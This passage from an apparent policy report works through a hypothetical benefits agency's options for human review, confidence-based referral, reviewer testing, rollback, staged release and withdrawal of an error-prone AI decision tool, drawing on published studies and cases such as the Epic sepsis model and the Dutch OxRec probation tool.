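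When a tool has been deciding cases by itself, recommendation-only mode is a reasonable first response while the agency looks for the cause of a failure, but it is a poor long-term answer to a fault that staff can't see. The example agency's best option within this mode is one-way permission for translated claims, with staff given the original documents and a fresh translation for the claims they decide themselves. To keep showing recommended denials, the agency has to raise the catch rate well above 50 percent. Reviewers would have to catch 180 of the 260 errors, or 69 percent, without wrongly refusing anyone the tool would have granted, to bring wrongful denials on translated claims down to 4 percent, or 80 a month.

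## How many errors does expanded human review catch?

In the amber zone, the example agency keeps the tool running and has staff look for its errors before they reach claimants. Whether this is enough depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, how many correct recommendations they overturn, and whether the agency has enough reviewers.

### Checking every claim

Suppose staff check all 2,000 translated claims for 20 minutes each. This takes about 667 hours a month, or five full-time reviewers. The tool wrongly recommended denying 260 of the claims, and reviewers catch half of those errors. But they also refuse 35 claims (2 percent of the other 1,740) that the tool correctly recommended granting. Together with the 130 errors they miss, this makes 165 wrongful denials, or 8 percent of all claims, still well above the 5 percent limit.

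The agency would do better not to check the recommended grants. Checking them takes 400 of the 667 hours and introduces all 35 new errors, while reviewers might catch only 10 of the 20 wrongful awards. By the agency's weights, this would do 175 units of harm to prevent 10. If staff check only the 800 recommended denials, they need 267 hours and 130 wrongful denials remain.

The table shows how many remain at other catch rates.

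| Catch rate | Staff check all 2,000 claims | Staff check only the 800 recommended denials |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 230 (11.5%) | 195 (9.8%) |
| 50% | 165 (8.2%) | 130 (6.5%) |
| 62% | 134 (6.7%) | 99 (4.9%) |
| 75% | 100 (5.0%) | 65 (3.3%) |
| 90% | 61 (3.0%) | 26 (1.3%) |

Review therefore needs a catch rate of 62 percent to meet the 5 percent limit if staff check only recommended denials, and 75 percent if they check everything. The 4 percent limit on monthly benefits would require about 69 and 83 percent, respectively.

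### Samples, second reviewers and double decisions

Checking a larger random sample protects few people. If staff check a random quarter of the recommended denials and catch half of the errors in that sample, they correct about 33 of the 260 errors. A random sample is the right way to measure errors, as in the blind audit, but checking it doesn't help claimants whose cases weren't selected.

A second reviewer could read the 670 recommended denials that the first one let stand. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the second would catch 65 of the remaining 130 errors, for another 223 hours of work. But if the first reviewer caught every error visible in the file and the other 130 come from faulty translations, the second would catch nothing. It makes more sense to give the second reviewer something the first didn't have, such as a new translation or a phone call with the claimant.

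In a blind double decision, two caseworkers decide the claim without seeing the tool's recommendation or each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. If staff working without the tool wrongly refuse 15 percent of translated claims, one caseworker would wrongly refuse 54 of the 260 people. Double decisions would reduce this to about 29, again assuming the caseworkers' errors are unrelated. At an hour and a half per decision, deciding each of the 800 claims twice would take 2,400 hours, plus the third readings. That much staff time is hard to justify for most benefit claims, but may be reasonable for a decision that is very hard to undo, such as taking a child into care.

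### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many systems save staff time by sending people only the cases about which the tool is unsure. The usual starting point is Chow's rule, from 1970, under which the tool abstains when its expected error would cost more than a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, a person should decide whenever

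c ≤ probability of a "yes" ≤ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the tool decides alone only when it is more than 80 percent sure. It makes the same decision whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure. The cost of a review can also differ between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so referring a claim that takes longer to review requires more doubt.

The thresholds change when one kind of error is worse than the other. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) sets out the general formulae. With the example agency's weights, if q is the probability that the claimant is entitled, a person should decide when

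cost of review < 5q and cost of review < 1 − q

If a review counts as 0.2 units of harm, the tool may deny a claim without review only when the chance that the claimant is entitled is below 4 percent, and may grant one without review when that chance is above 80 percent. These figures assume that reviewers are always right. If they catch only half of the wrongful denials, reviewing a denial prevents half as much harm, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of entitlement is above 8 percent.

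The rule also assumes that the tool's probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It describes methods that instead cap the share of cases referred. A cap helps an agency with a fixed number of reviewers, but whether a claimant gets a human check then depends on how many reviewers the agency has.

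The same confidence threshold can send very different numbers of cases to human review, depending on how the model is configured. In *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke of University College London (2026) had eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, but a rule that referred every answer with a score below 0.99 flagged 0.9 percent of answers in one configuration and 41.0 percent in another. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the procedure could take the score from a point before the final answer, so the scores did not always measure the same thing. At these rates, an agency with 20,000 claims a month would refer 180 claims with the first configuration and 8,200 with the second, which would take 60 and 2,733 hours to review. A developer could cause such a change by rewording a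 prompt. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as a governance decision that needs a named owner, and its design stores the threshold with every record it affects.

Disagreement between several AI answers is another possible signal of uncertainty. In Yorke's experiment, the eight configurations disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. When all eight agreed, accuracy was only 79 percent, and on 191 questions their shared answer differed from the human coders' answer. An agency that referred only disagreements for human review would miss those shared errors.

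Two tools with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At the example agency's volume, the first would need 1,920 more reviews a month. The comparison comes from *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes reporting reliability, the burden of oversight and operating cost together for each combination of people and AI. An agency choosing between two tools should ask for all three measures.

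Routing by confidence can also widen the gap between the worst segment and the others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low often raises average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Suppose the example tool refers the tenth of claims in each segment with the lowest confidence scores. Among standard claims, this tenth includes 360 of the 540 errors, so the error rate on the rest falls from 3 to 1.1 percent. Among translated claims, the tool gives its misreadings high confidence scores, so the referred tenth includes only 30 of the 260 errors and the rate on the rest falls only from 13 to 12.8 percent. The overall rate still falls from 4 to 2.3 percent. The study found that abstention can work well for models that are already equally accurate across groups, but the example tool is not.

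Referral helps only if people do well on the referred cases, and showing them the tool's answer can undermine this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 items about which a model had low confidence. When one form of help included the model's suggestion, they adopted it 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right but did not improve significantly on items it got wrong. This problem did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. The agency therefore has good reason to hide the tool's recommendation on referred cases.

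More elaborate systems learn who should decide each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) trains a model on past decisions to predict how likely each person is to get a case wrong. An optimiser then assigns all the cases at once, to people or to the AI, to minimise the total cost of errors within each person's workload limit. In tests on fraud detection, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average compared with other methods. The analysts were simulated, in teams of nine, and did not get tired or learn from the assignments. The method also needs past decisions with known correct answers, which a benefits agency has only for the claims it has audited.

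### Should people judge every case?

The best evidence on dividing cases comes from two experiments led by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a 2024 test of five arrangements. Paid participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement. An August 2026 update predicts how the same people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with internet access.

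| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o (measured) | Correct with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | – |
| People, who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 83.0% (predicted) |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% (measured) |
| AI where it is confident, people for the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% (predicted) |

With GPT-4o, people who made the final decision on every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone. The best arrangement gave them only the statements to which the AI assigned a probability between 33 and 69 percent. Showing people the AI's assessment of those statements made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 74.7 percent without it. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was most uncertain, yet they still overruled the certain assessments too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this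 overruling mainly to people's overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16 percent were false.

Human review of every case does more harm to accuracy when the model is stronger. With GPT-5.6 Sol, having people decide every statement would lower accuracy by a predicted 3.4 points. The best division of work between people and the model would give people 13.9 percent of statements and raise accuracy by only 0.3 points. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. Some of the model's apparent errors came from the answer key. Of 20 that the researchers checked by hand, 12 had a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

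In the other experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The correct answers came from a panel of five experienced radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The predictions made readings more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading as independent of their own although both came from the same image. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their readings. In the best division of cases, the AI alone or a radiologist alone decided most of them, and few went to a radiologist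 who could see the AI's prediction.

Reviewers may behave differently in hospitals than in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied the routine use of AI in 35,896 patients scanned for blood clots in the lung. It concluded that radiologists exercised active judgement rather than passively accepting or rejecting the AI's findings. This is evidence against the view that reviewers approve whatever the AI produces. But active judgement can still be poor, as it was for most of the bail judges who overrode their tool.

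A simple calculation shows when reviewers make a tool's results worse. They remove errors at the catch rate c and add errors by spoiling a share f of the other cases, so checking every case reduces errors only if

tool's error rate > f ÷ (c + f)

If reviewers catch 50 percent of errors and spoil 2 percent of other claims, the break-even error rate is 3.8 percent. Translated claims are far above that rate, while standard claims are below it at 3 percent. If the same reviewers checked all 18,000 standard claims, they would correct 270 wrongful denials and add 349, raising the total from 540 to 619. An agency that extends full review to every segment as a precaution could therefore refuse more entitled people. Checking only recommended denials avoids this, though some correct denials will become wrongful awards.

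Both experiments favour letting AI decide the cases it is confident about, but a benefits agency can't simply copy that approach. The fact-checking experiment counted every error equally, and the researchers first corrected the AI's probabilities against thousands of known answers. The example agency would have to make that correction for each segment, because a score of 95 percent might mean 95 percent accuracy on standard claims but 80 percent on translated ones. The safest approach is to let the tool approve claims when it is confident, as New Zealand's accident insurer does, and have reviewers focus on possible denials.

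### Review time

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly must not exceed the time reviewers have. Otherwise, either some outputs get no review or all of them get a shallower one. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

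Reviewers may become more selective about what they check as their queue grows, even if no one tells them to. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), this happens because each extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it. The model also assumes that reviewers catch the easiest errors in the first minutes and fewer errors with each further minute. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on drafts with a planted wrong figure, offers some support for this assumption. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the source, and all of them when it could make nine lookups.

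The table applies the same assumption to the 800 recommended denials, namely that 20 minutes of review catches half of the errors and each further 20 minutes catches half of those left.

| Minutes per claim | Catch rate | Hours a month | Wrongful denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 133 | 184 (9.2%) |
| 20 | 50% | 267 | 130 (6.5%) |
| 30 | 65% | 400 | 92 (4.6%) |
| 40 | 75% | 533 | 65 (3.3%) |
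| 50 | 82% | 667 | 46 (2.3%) |

The last row uses the same 667 hours as a 20-minute check of all 2,000 claims. Checking every claim leaves 165 wrongful denials, and concentrating the time on recommended denials would cut that number by more than two-thirds. The curve is an assumption, though, and if reviewers have only the faulty translation, it will overstate how many errors they catch.

Some officials already doubt that agencies have the staff for human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring.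 An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. Rojas was talking about agents in IT and networks, not benefit claims, but a department that can't staff the review of its network tools may well struggle to supply five extra reviewers for one segment of claims.

Hiring alone may not solve the problem if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years when the review load grows by 30 percent a year. Naito proposes capping the load admitted to review, measured by countable features such as length. The analysis is theoretical and concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit any amount. A benefits agency has a more limited pool of claimants, although AI may help them send longer claims and more appeals. The agency can't turn away people who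 need money, but it can control how many types of claim it gives to the tool, and it should not add a type until it has enough reviewers to check those claims.

A cap can also apply to each reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends a maximum load per reviewer, risk tier and period. The organisation would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each case. If the load exceeded the cap, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority work or get more reviewers. The report concerns groups of interacting AI agents and offers these measures as proposals, without test results. In the example agency, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each claim and works 130 hours a month can check at most 260 recommended denials, and fewer after breaks, training and phone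 calls.

### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

All of these plans need a measured catch rate. The blind audit measures it for real errors, but slowly and imprecisely. A month's audit of translated claims should find about 49 wrongful recommendations. If reviewers had caught half of them, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate would be about 37 to 63 percent.

The agency can get a faster answer by adding claims with known errors to the review queue, with the same safeguards it uses when testing the tool on settled cases. If it adds 100 and reviewers catch 50, the interval for the catch rate is 40 to 60 percent. Reviewers would have to catch at least 72 to show that the rate is above the 62 percent needed to meet the 5 percent limit. Reviewing the 100 claims takes 50 hours at 30 minutes each.

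The inserted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. Impossible dates of birth are easy to catch, so a test full of them would not measure how well reviewers catch mistranslated medical letters. The agency can use wrong recommendations from past audits. It should also include some correct recommendations, or reviewers who reject everything will get a perfect score.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many errors reviewers catch under normal pressure with how many they catch when they have enough time, which helps identify the cause of a poor result. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors with an hour for each claim but only 50 percent on an ordinary day, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer cases. If they catch 50 percent either way, more time won't help, and they probably lack training or the right documents.

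*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, adds a check that compares reviewers' override rate with the tool's measured error rate and needs no inserted cases. At the measured error rate, about 52 of 160 recommended denials on translated claims would be wrong, so a reviewer who overrides only five is almost certainly not reviewing them. The paper also calls for regular practice without the tool, because reviewers who can no longer decide a claim unaided can't be expected to notice the tool's errors.

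Inserted errors are even more useful when the tool is accurate. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer may go for days without seeing an error and stop looking. The tests keep reviewers looking and show when they have stopped. Staff should know that the agency runs these tests, and managers should use the results first to set workloads. If reviewers fear punishment for every missed test, they have a reason to override any recommendation they doubt, and they will override more correct ones as a result.

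### When review capacity runs out

Suppose the agency needs 400 hours a month to check recommended denials on translated claims, but cuts leave it with two of its three reviewers, who have 260 hours between them. If they spread this time over all 800 claims, each claim gets 19.5 minutes, and by the earlier curve about 132 people are wrongly refused, which is over the limit. If they keep to 30 minutes per claim, they check 520 claims and wrongly refuse about 60 people. The other 280 claimants, 91 of whom are entitled to the benefit, have to wait.

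The agency should keep the 30 minutes, because hurried reviews let through additional wrongful refusals that go unnoticed in a way that a queue does not. But making claims wait can only be temporary, since the queue would grow by 280 claims a month and after three months would exceed a month's intake of recommended denials.

The agency also shouldn't let unchecked denials take effect to clear the queue. Almost a third of the recommended denials on translated claims are wrong. Letting all 800 stand would do 1,300 units of harm, while paying all 800 claimants would do 540. Most agencies have no power to pay people they haven't found eligible. But if someone already receives a benefit, the agency can often keep paying until a person has read the file, and some programmes allow provisional payments on new claims. For standard claims, where only a tenth of the recommended denials are wrong, paying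 all the claimants would do more harm (4,860 units) than letting the denials stand (2,700 units).

Switching the tool off would make the shortage worse, because deciding the 800 claims from scratch takes 1,200 hours, three times as long as checking them. Under HAIF's rule, work goes back to people when too few of them are available to check it. This suits a team that can postpone the work, but in a benefits agency it would lengthen the queue.

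So the agency has to find about 140 hours a month, roughly one more reviewer. It should first stop any checks of recommended grants, then borrow staff from claims in the lower risk tier that are within their limit. It should not take the hours from the audit, which uses 745 a month, because without the audit it can't tell whether the review is working. Managers should agree in advance how long the queue may get before they take these steps, for example two weeks' worth of claims. If they still can't find the staff, a senior official should decide between longer waits and a higher error rate, and put the decision in writing. Otherwise the reviewers will make that choice themselves through how long they spend on each claim.

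## When should a tool be rolled back, and to what?

It makes sense to go back to an earlier version when an update caused the errors, and to work without the tool when no available version is good enough and staff would do better alone. An agency may be unable to do either at short notice because it didn't keep the old version and no longer has enough people to do the work by hand.

### What a version rollback requires

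A tool's recommendations depend on more than its model. Lonkar argues that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure, with a package that includes the prior configuration, the versions of connected software and any steps needed to convert stored data. A tool that supports case decisions needs at least the following:

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model, or a fixed version that the vendor still runs | The agency has nothing to reinstall |
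| Prompts, and any guidance documents the tool consults | The same model gives different answers |
| Decision thresholds and alert settings | The same score leads to a different recommendation |
| The input format, including what each field means | The old version misreads new data |
| Test cases, with results for each segment | Staff can't check that the restored version works as it did before |

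The input format is easy to overlook because other teams usually control it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, warned that even a routine update to a hospital's records system can change how it defines a variable and so cause wrong predictions. Suppose the example agency switched from weekly to monthly income figures in May. If it reinstated the April version of its tool in June, the tool would treat a monthly income of $1,600 as weekly and recommend denying people who qualify.

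Rolling back to an old version can also bring back old rules. If the income limit rose in July, the June version would still apply the lower limit. The agency should test a restored version on settled cases, with the answers updated for current law, before using it on live claims.

Even a successful rollback helps only people whose claims are still undecided. Claims that the agency refused because of the faulty version stay refused unless it reopens them.

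### When the earlier version is no better

Suppose the agency's translation supplier changes the layout of its documents and the tool misreads the new layout. The tool hasn't changed, so last month's version will make the same mistakes.

The agency can test whether a rollback would help by running both versions on recent claims that auditors have already decided. A rollback should help if the earlier version errs in 5 percent of translated claims and the current one in 13 percent, but it won't if both err in about 13 percent. The test takes almost no staff time, but the agency has to reweight the results. Its monthly audit covers only 100 of the 1,200 translated claims that the current version recommended granting, so each audited claim in this group that the earlier version would wrongly deny has to be counted as 12.

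In April 2020, the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic Sepsis Model. The tool, made by the records-software company Epic, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, attributed the decision to false alerts caused by the COVID-19 pandemic, which had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. An earlier version of the model would have had the same problem, because the disease was new.

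One hospital paused its sepsis model three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21 percent three weeks after. The number of alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43 percent even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent.

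Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they pointed out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched, which is a good argument for the pause. However, the pause left those same staff to recognise sepsis without the alerts, and neither publication reports whether they did so later or less often. The case is good evidence that staff complaints can get a tool paused within weeks, but we can't tell from it whether the pause helped patients.

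A newer version may not solve such problems either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 of the Epic model in one regional health system. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a time. With this muting taken into account, the model's score for telling patients with and without sepsis apart fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An early false alarm can mute a later alert that matters, so a hospital that changed the model's version but kept the muting rule could still have this problem.

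### When the vendor controls the version

Many organisations use a language model that runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor can retire a version or change the model while keeping the same name, so the organisation may not be able to roll back to an earlier version. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of their control.

The agency can also detect unannounced changes by running the settled test cases every week, not only after announced updates. If the number of wrongly recommended denials jumps from about 10 in 200 test claims to 26, either the vendor or the agency's staff have changed something.

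The agency can reduce its dependence on the vendor through a contract that names a fixed version and requires notice before the vendor changes or retires it. Four months' notice would be a sensible minimum for the example agency, because it wants three months of audits before it trusts a new version. Vendors can reasonably resist, since old versions cost money to run and may have security flaws. The agency could instead run a model whose files it holds, but then it has to maintain and secure the model itself. If it has neither option, its plan for a failed update should rely on extra review or on withdrawing the tool.

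### Releasing an update in stages

A staged or "canary" release gives an agency a chance to find a bad update before every claimant is exposed to it. The agency uses the new version for a small share of cases and keeps the old one for the rest.

Suppose the example agency uses an updated tool on a random 5 percent of claims for a month, which is 900 standard claims and 100 translated ones. The old version wrongly recommends denial in 5 percent of translated claims and the new one in 13 percent. A full release would add 160 wrong recommendations on translated claims, but the staged release adds 8. If reviewers catch half, 4 more people wrongly lose a benefit under the staged release, compared with 80 under a full release.

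Auditing all 100 translated claims in the trial takes about 150 hours. Stopping the release at 10 errors, the same threshold as in a segment audit of 100 claims, would catch this update 85 percent of the time. Random selection matters because if the trial ran in a single office, that office's unusual claims could look like a fault in the update.

Lonkar adds that the version must not change during the trial, and that the organisation needs a stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. For a system that can alter records or trigger other processes, shadow running may be safer than a small live release.

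This method is harder to use for small segments. Each month the agency receives 500 one-off claims with translated documents, so giving the update 5 percent of them would test it on only 25. The agency can give the update a larger share of that segment or run the trial for longer. But at VA's pace of updates, a month-long trial would take up at least half the time each version is in use.

### Comparing the tool with the real fallback

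Withdrawing the tool leaves decisions to the agency's current staff, who may be fewer and less practised than before the tool arrived. For translated claims, the tool and its reviewers cause 670 units of harm a month. Staff working alone would make about 120 wrongful awards, so withdrawal reduces harm only if they also make fewer than 110 wrongful denials, an error rate of 5.5 percent. If their rate was 4 percent before the tool arrived, a modest loss of skill that raised it to 5.5 percent would cancel the benefit.

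The most prominent evidence that this can happen comes from bowel examinations. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

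The researchers compared 795 examinations from the roughly three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the roughly three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the AI's introduction and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

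There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill:

- The study was not randomised, and conditions changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI.
- Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, which would have meant more than 36 percent. Different patients or a heavier workload may have lowered detection in both groups, though doctors may also have looked less carefully when the AI was on.
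- The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. This can happen by chance, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

A doctor may also be less alert on a day without AI and still be as capable as before. In a published letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if the organisation preserves the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers called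 their work "hypothesis-generating".

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they lost it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone.

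The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss, because the interval around the estimate for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence is too limited to assume that caseworkers get worse by any particular amount, especially since deciding a claim is very different from spotting a polyp. But it does make an old baseline unreliable, so an agency should measure how well its staff work alone before it counts on them as the fallback.

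### The pause of a Dutch probation tool

The Dutch probation service had to plan such a fallback in 2026. Its officers used the OxRec tool to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person would reoffend, and compared the result with their own judgement before advising prosecutors, courts and prisons. They used it about 44,000 times a year, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid).

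The inspectorate found that the service's software had swapped the formula for people in detention with the one for everyone else. It therefore overstated the risk for people outside detention and understated it for detainees. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter from the justice ministry to parliament, reports estimates that, without the errors, about 21 percent of cases would have had a different risk category for reoffending in general, and about 6 percent for violent reoffending.

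Rolling back to an earlier version could not have helped, because the software had been wrong since the service introduced it. State secretary Claudia van Bruggen (2026) dates that introduction to 2018 in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*. The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused the tool on 12 February 2026. The inspectorate had also raised concerns about outdated data and about two variables, neighbourhood and income, that could lead to discrimination. An outside requirement or finding, rather than a preset error limit, prompted the pause, as it did for the US federal uses withdrawn at the April 2026 deadline.

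During the pause, officers still assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. The service agreed the change with the prosecutors, courts and prison authorities that use its advice. The ministry said that careful preparation had taken some time. At 44,000 uses a year, each month of preparation meant about 3,700 more uses of the tool. A fallback prepared in advance would have shortened the preparation.

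The service kept using three other risk tools in certain sex-offence cases. The inspectorate had found that the service could not show it was using these responsibly either, but the ministry considered a pause unnecessary. The withdrawal was partial, and the strictest response applied only to the tool with known software errors.

The ministry gave no error rate for officers working without OxRec, so readers of its letter can't tell whether the advice is now better. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend'* (2026), van Bruggen told a member of parliament that there were no known cases of anyone demonstrably receiving an unjustly harsher punishment. That is weak reassurance, because the ministry also said it couldn't establish afterwards whether the wrong scores had changed any advice.

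Pilots are easier to stop, because staff usually still know the old way of working. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) describes how Nebraska Medicine, a US hospital system, ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry when accuracy levelled off near 80 percent. When Amsterdam's pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had never stopped doing the job.

### Withdrawing the tool from one segment

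The example agency could remove the tool from the 2,000 translated claims and keep it for the other 18,000. The table compares this option with the alternatives. Where it gives two figures, the first assumes that staff alone wrongly deny 4 percent of translated claims and the second assumes 15 percent. The earlier version makes errors in 5 percent of translated claims, and reviewers catch half of the wrongful denials from either version. The hours in the table exclude the time staff already spend reviewing recommendations.

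| Option | Hours of unaided work a month | Wrongful denials | Wrongful awards | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool for all claims | 0 | 400 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Reinstate the earlier version for translated claims | 0 | 320 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Hide the tool's denials on translated claims | 1,200 | 284 or 324 | 316 | 1,736 or 1,936 |
| Withdraw the tool from translated claims | 3,000 | 350 or 570 | 300 | 2,050 or 3,150 |
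| Withdraw the tool from all claims | 21,000 | 800 or 1,020 | 1,200 | 5,200 or 6,300 |

Withdrawing the tool everywhere would be a serious mistake. It would take seven times as many hours as the partial withdrawal and would more than double the harm, because the tool and its reviewers handle standard claims much better than staff alone do.

The partial withdrawal helps only if staff do well on translated claims. Even then, reinstating a working earlier version does less harm and costs almost nothing. If no such version exists, one-way permission does less harm than full withdrawal from the segment at either baseline. It hides only the tool's recommended denials and keeps its recommended grants, which are nearly always right. Full withdrawal is better when the fault also makes the grants unreliable, or when the tool's summaries mislead staff whatever it recommends.

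The 3,000 hours require 23 full-time staff. If the agency can spare only 10, they can decide about 867 translated claims a month, leaving 1,133 people waiting, about 816 of them entitled to the benefit. After three months the queue holds 3,400 claims, almost four months of work for those 10 staff. At the lower baseline, the withdrawal prevents 150 units of harm on each month's claims. If a month's delay does at least a fifth of a unit of harm to each entitled person, the first month's waiting does more harm than the withdrawal prevents. Ten staff could still decide the 800 recommended denials.

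If borrowing the other 13 from standard claims lowered the catch rate there from 50 to 40 percent, reviewers would miss another 54 wrongful denials a month. That is more than the 50 the withdrawal prevents when staff wrongly refuse 4 percent of translated claims.

### Who may order a stop, and how to rehearse it

At Michigan, nurses reported the problem and a standing committee made the decision. The Dutch inspectorate called for a quick repair or a suspension, and the probation service decided to pause. In both cases, the people who found the failure needed someone else to act, so an agency should name that person in advance, along with a deputy for nights and holidays.

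The same official can confirm the short pauses that caseworkers start, but someone more senior needs to decide on a longer withdrawal, because it takes staff from other work. The official should not be the manager whose targets depend on fast decisions, and the vendor should have no veto. The software also needs a separate switch for each segment. If the agency can only turn off the whole tool, it has to choose between leaving 260 wrong recommendations in place and finding 21,000 hours of staff time.

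A written fallback plan can fail because, for example, new staff have never decided a claim unaided or can't open the original documents. The agency can test the plan by deciding a random 5 percent of translated claims without the tool every month. This covers 100 claims and takes 150 hours, roughly one full-time post, and a different group of caseworkers does it each time. The test shows how long the work takes and gives staff the practice without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

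If auditors check these decisions, the agency also gets a current baseline. A year's 1,200 decisions would be enough to estimate a 4 percent error rate to within about one percentage point. Like any baseline from staff who normally use the tool, it may not predict how they would perform during a long withdrawal. They could do better as they regained practice, or worse as they got tired and fell behind.

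Occasional rehearsals won't reveal that last problem, so once or twice a year one office should handle all its translated claims without the tool for a full week and count how many are still undecided at the end.

### Bringing the tool back

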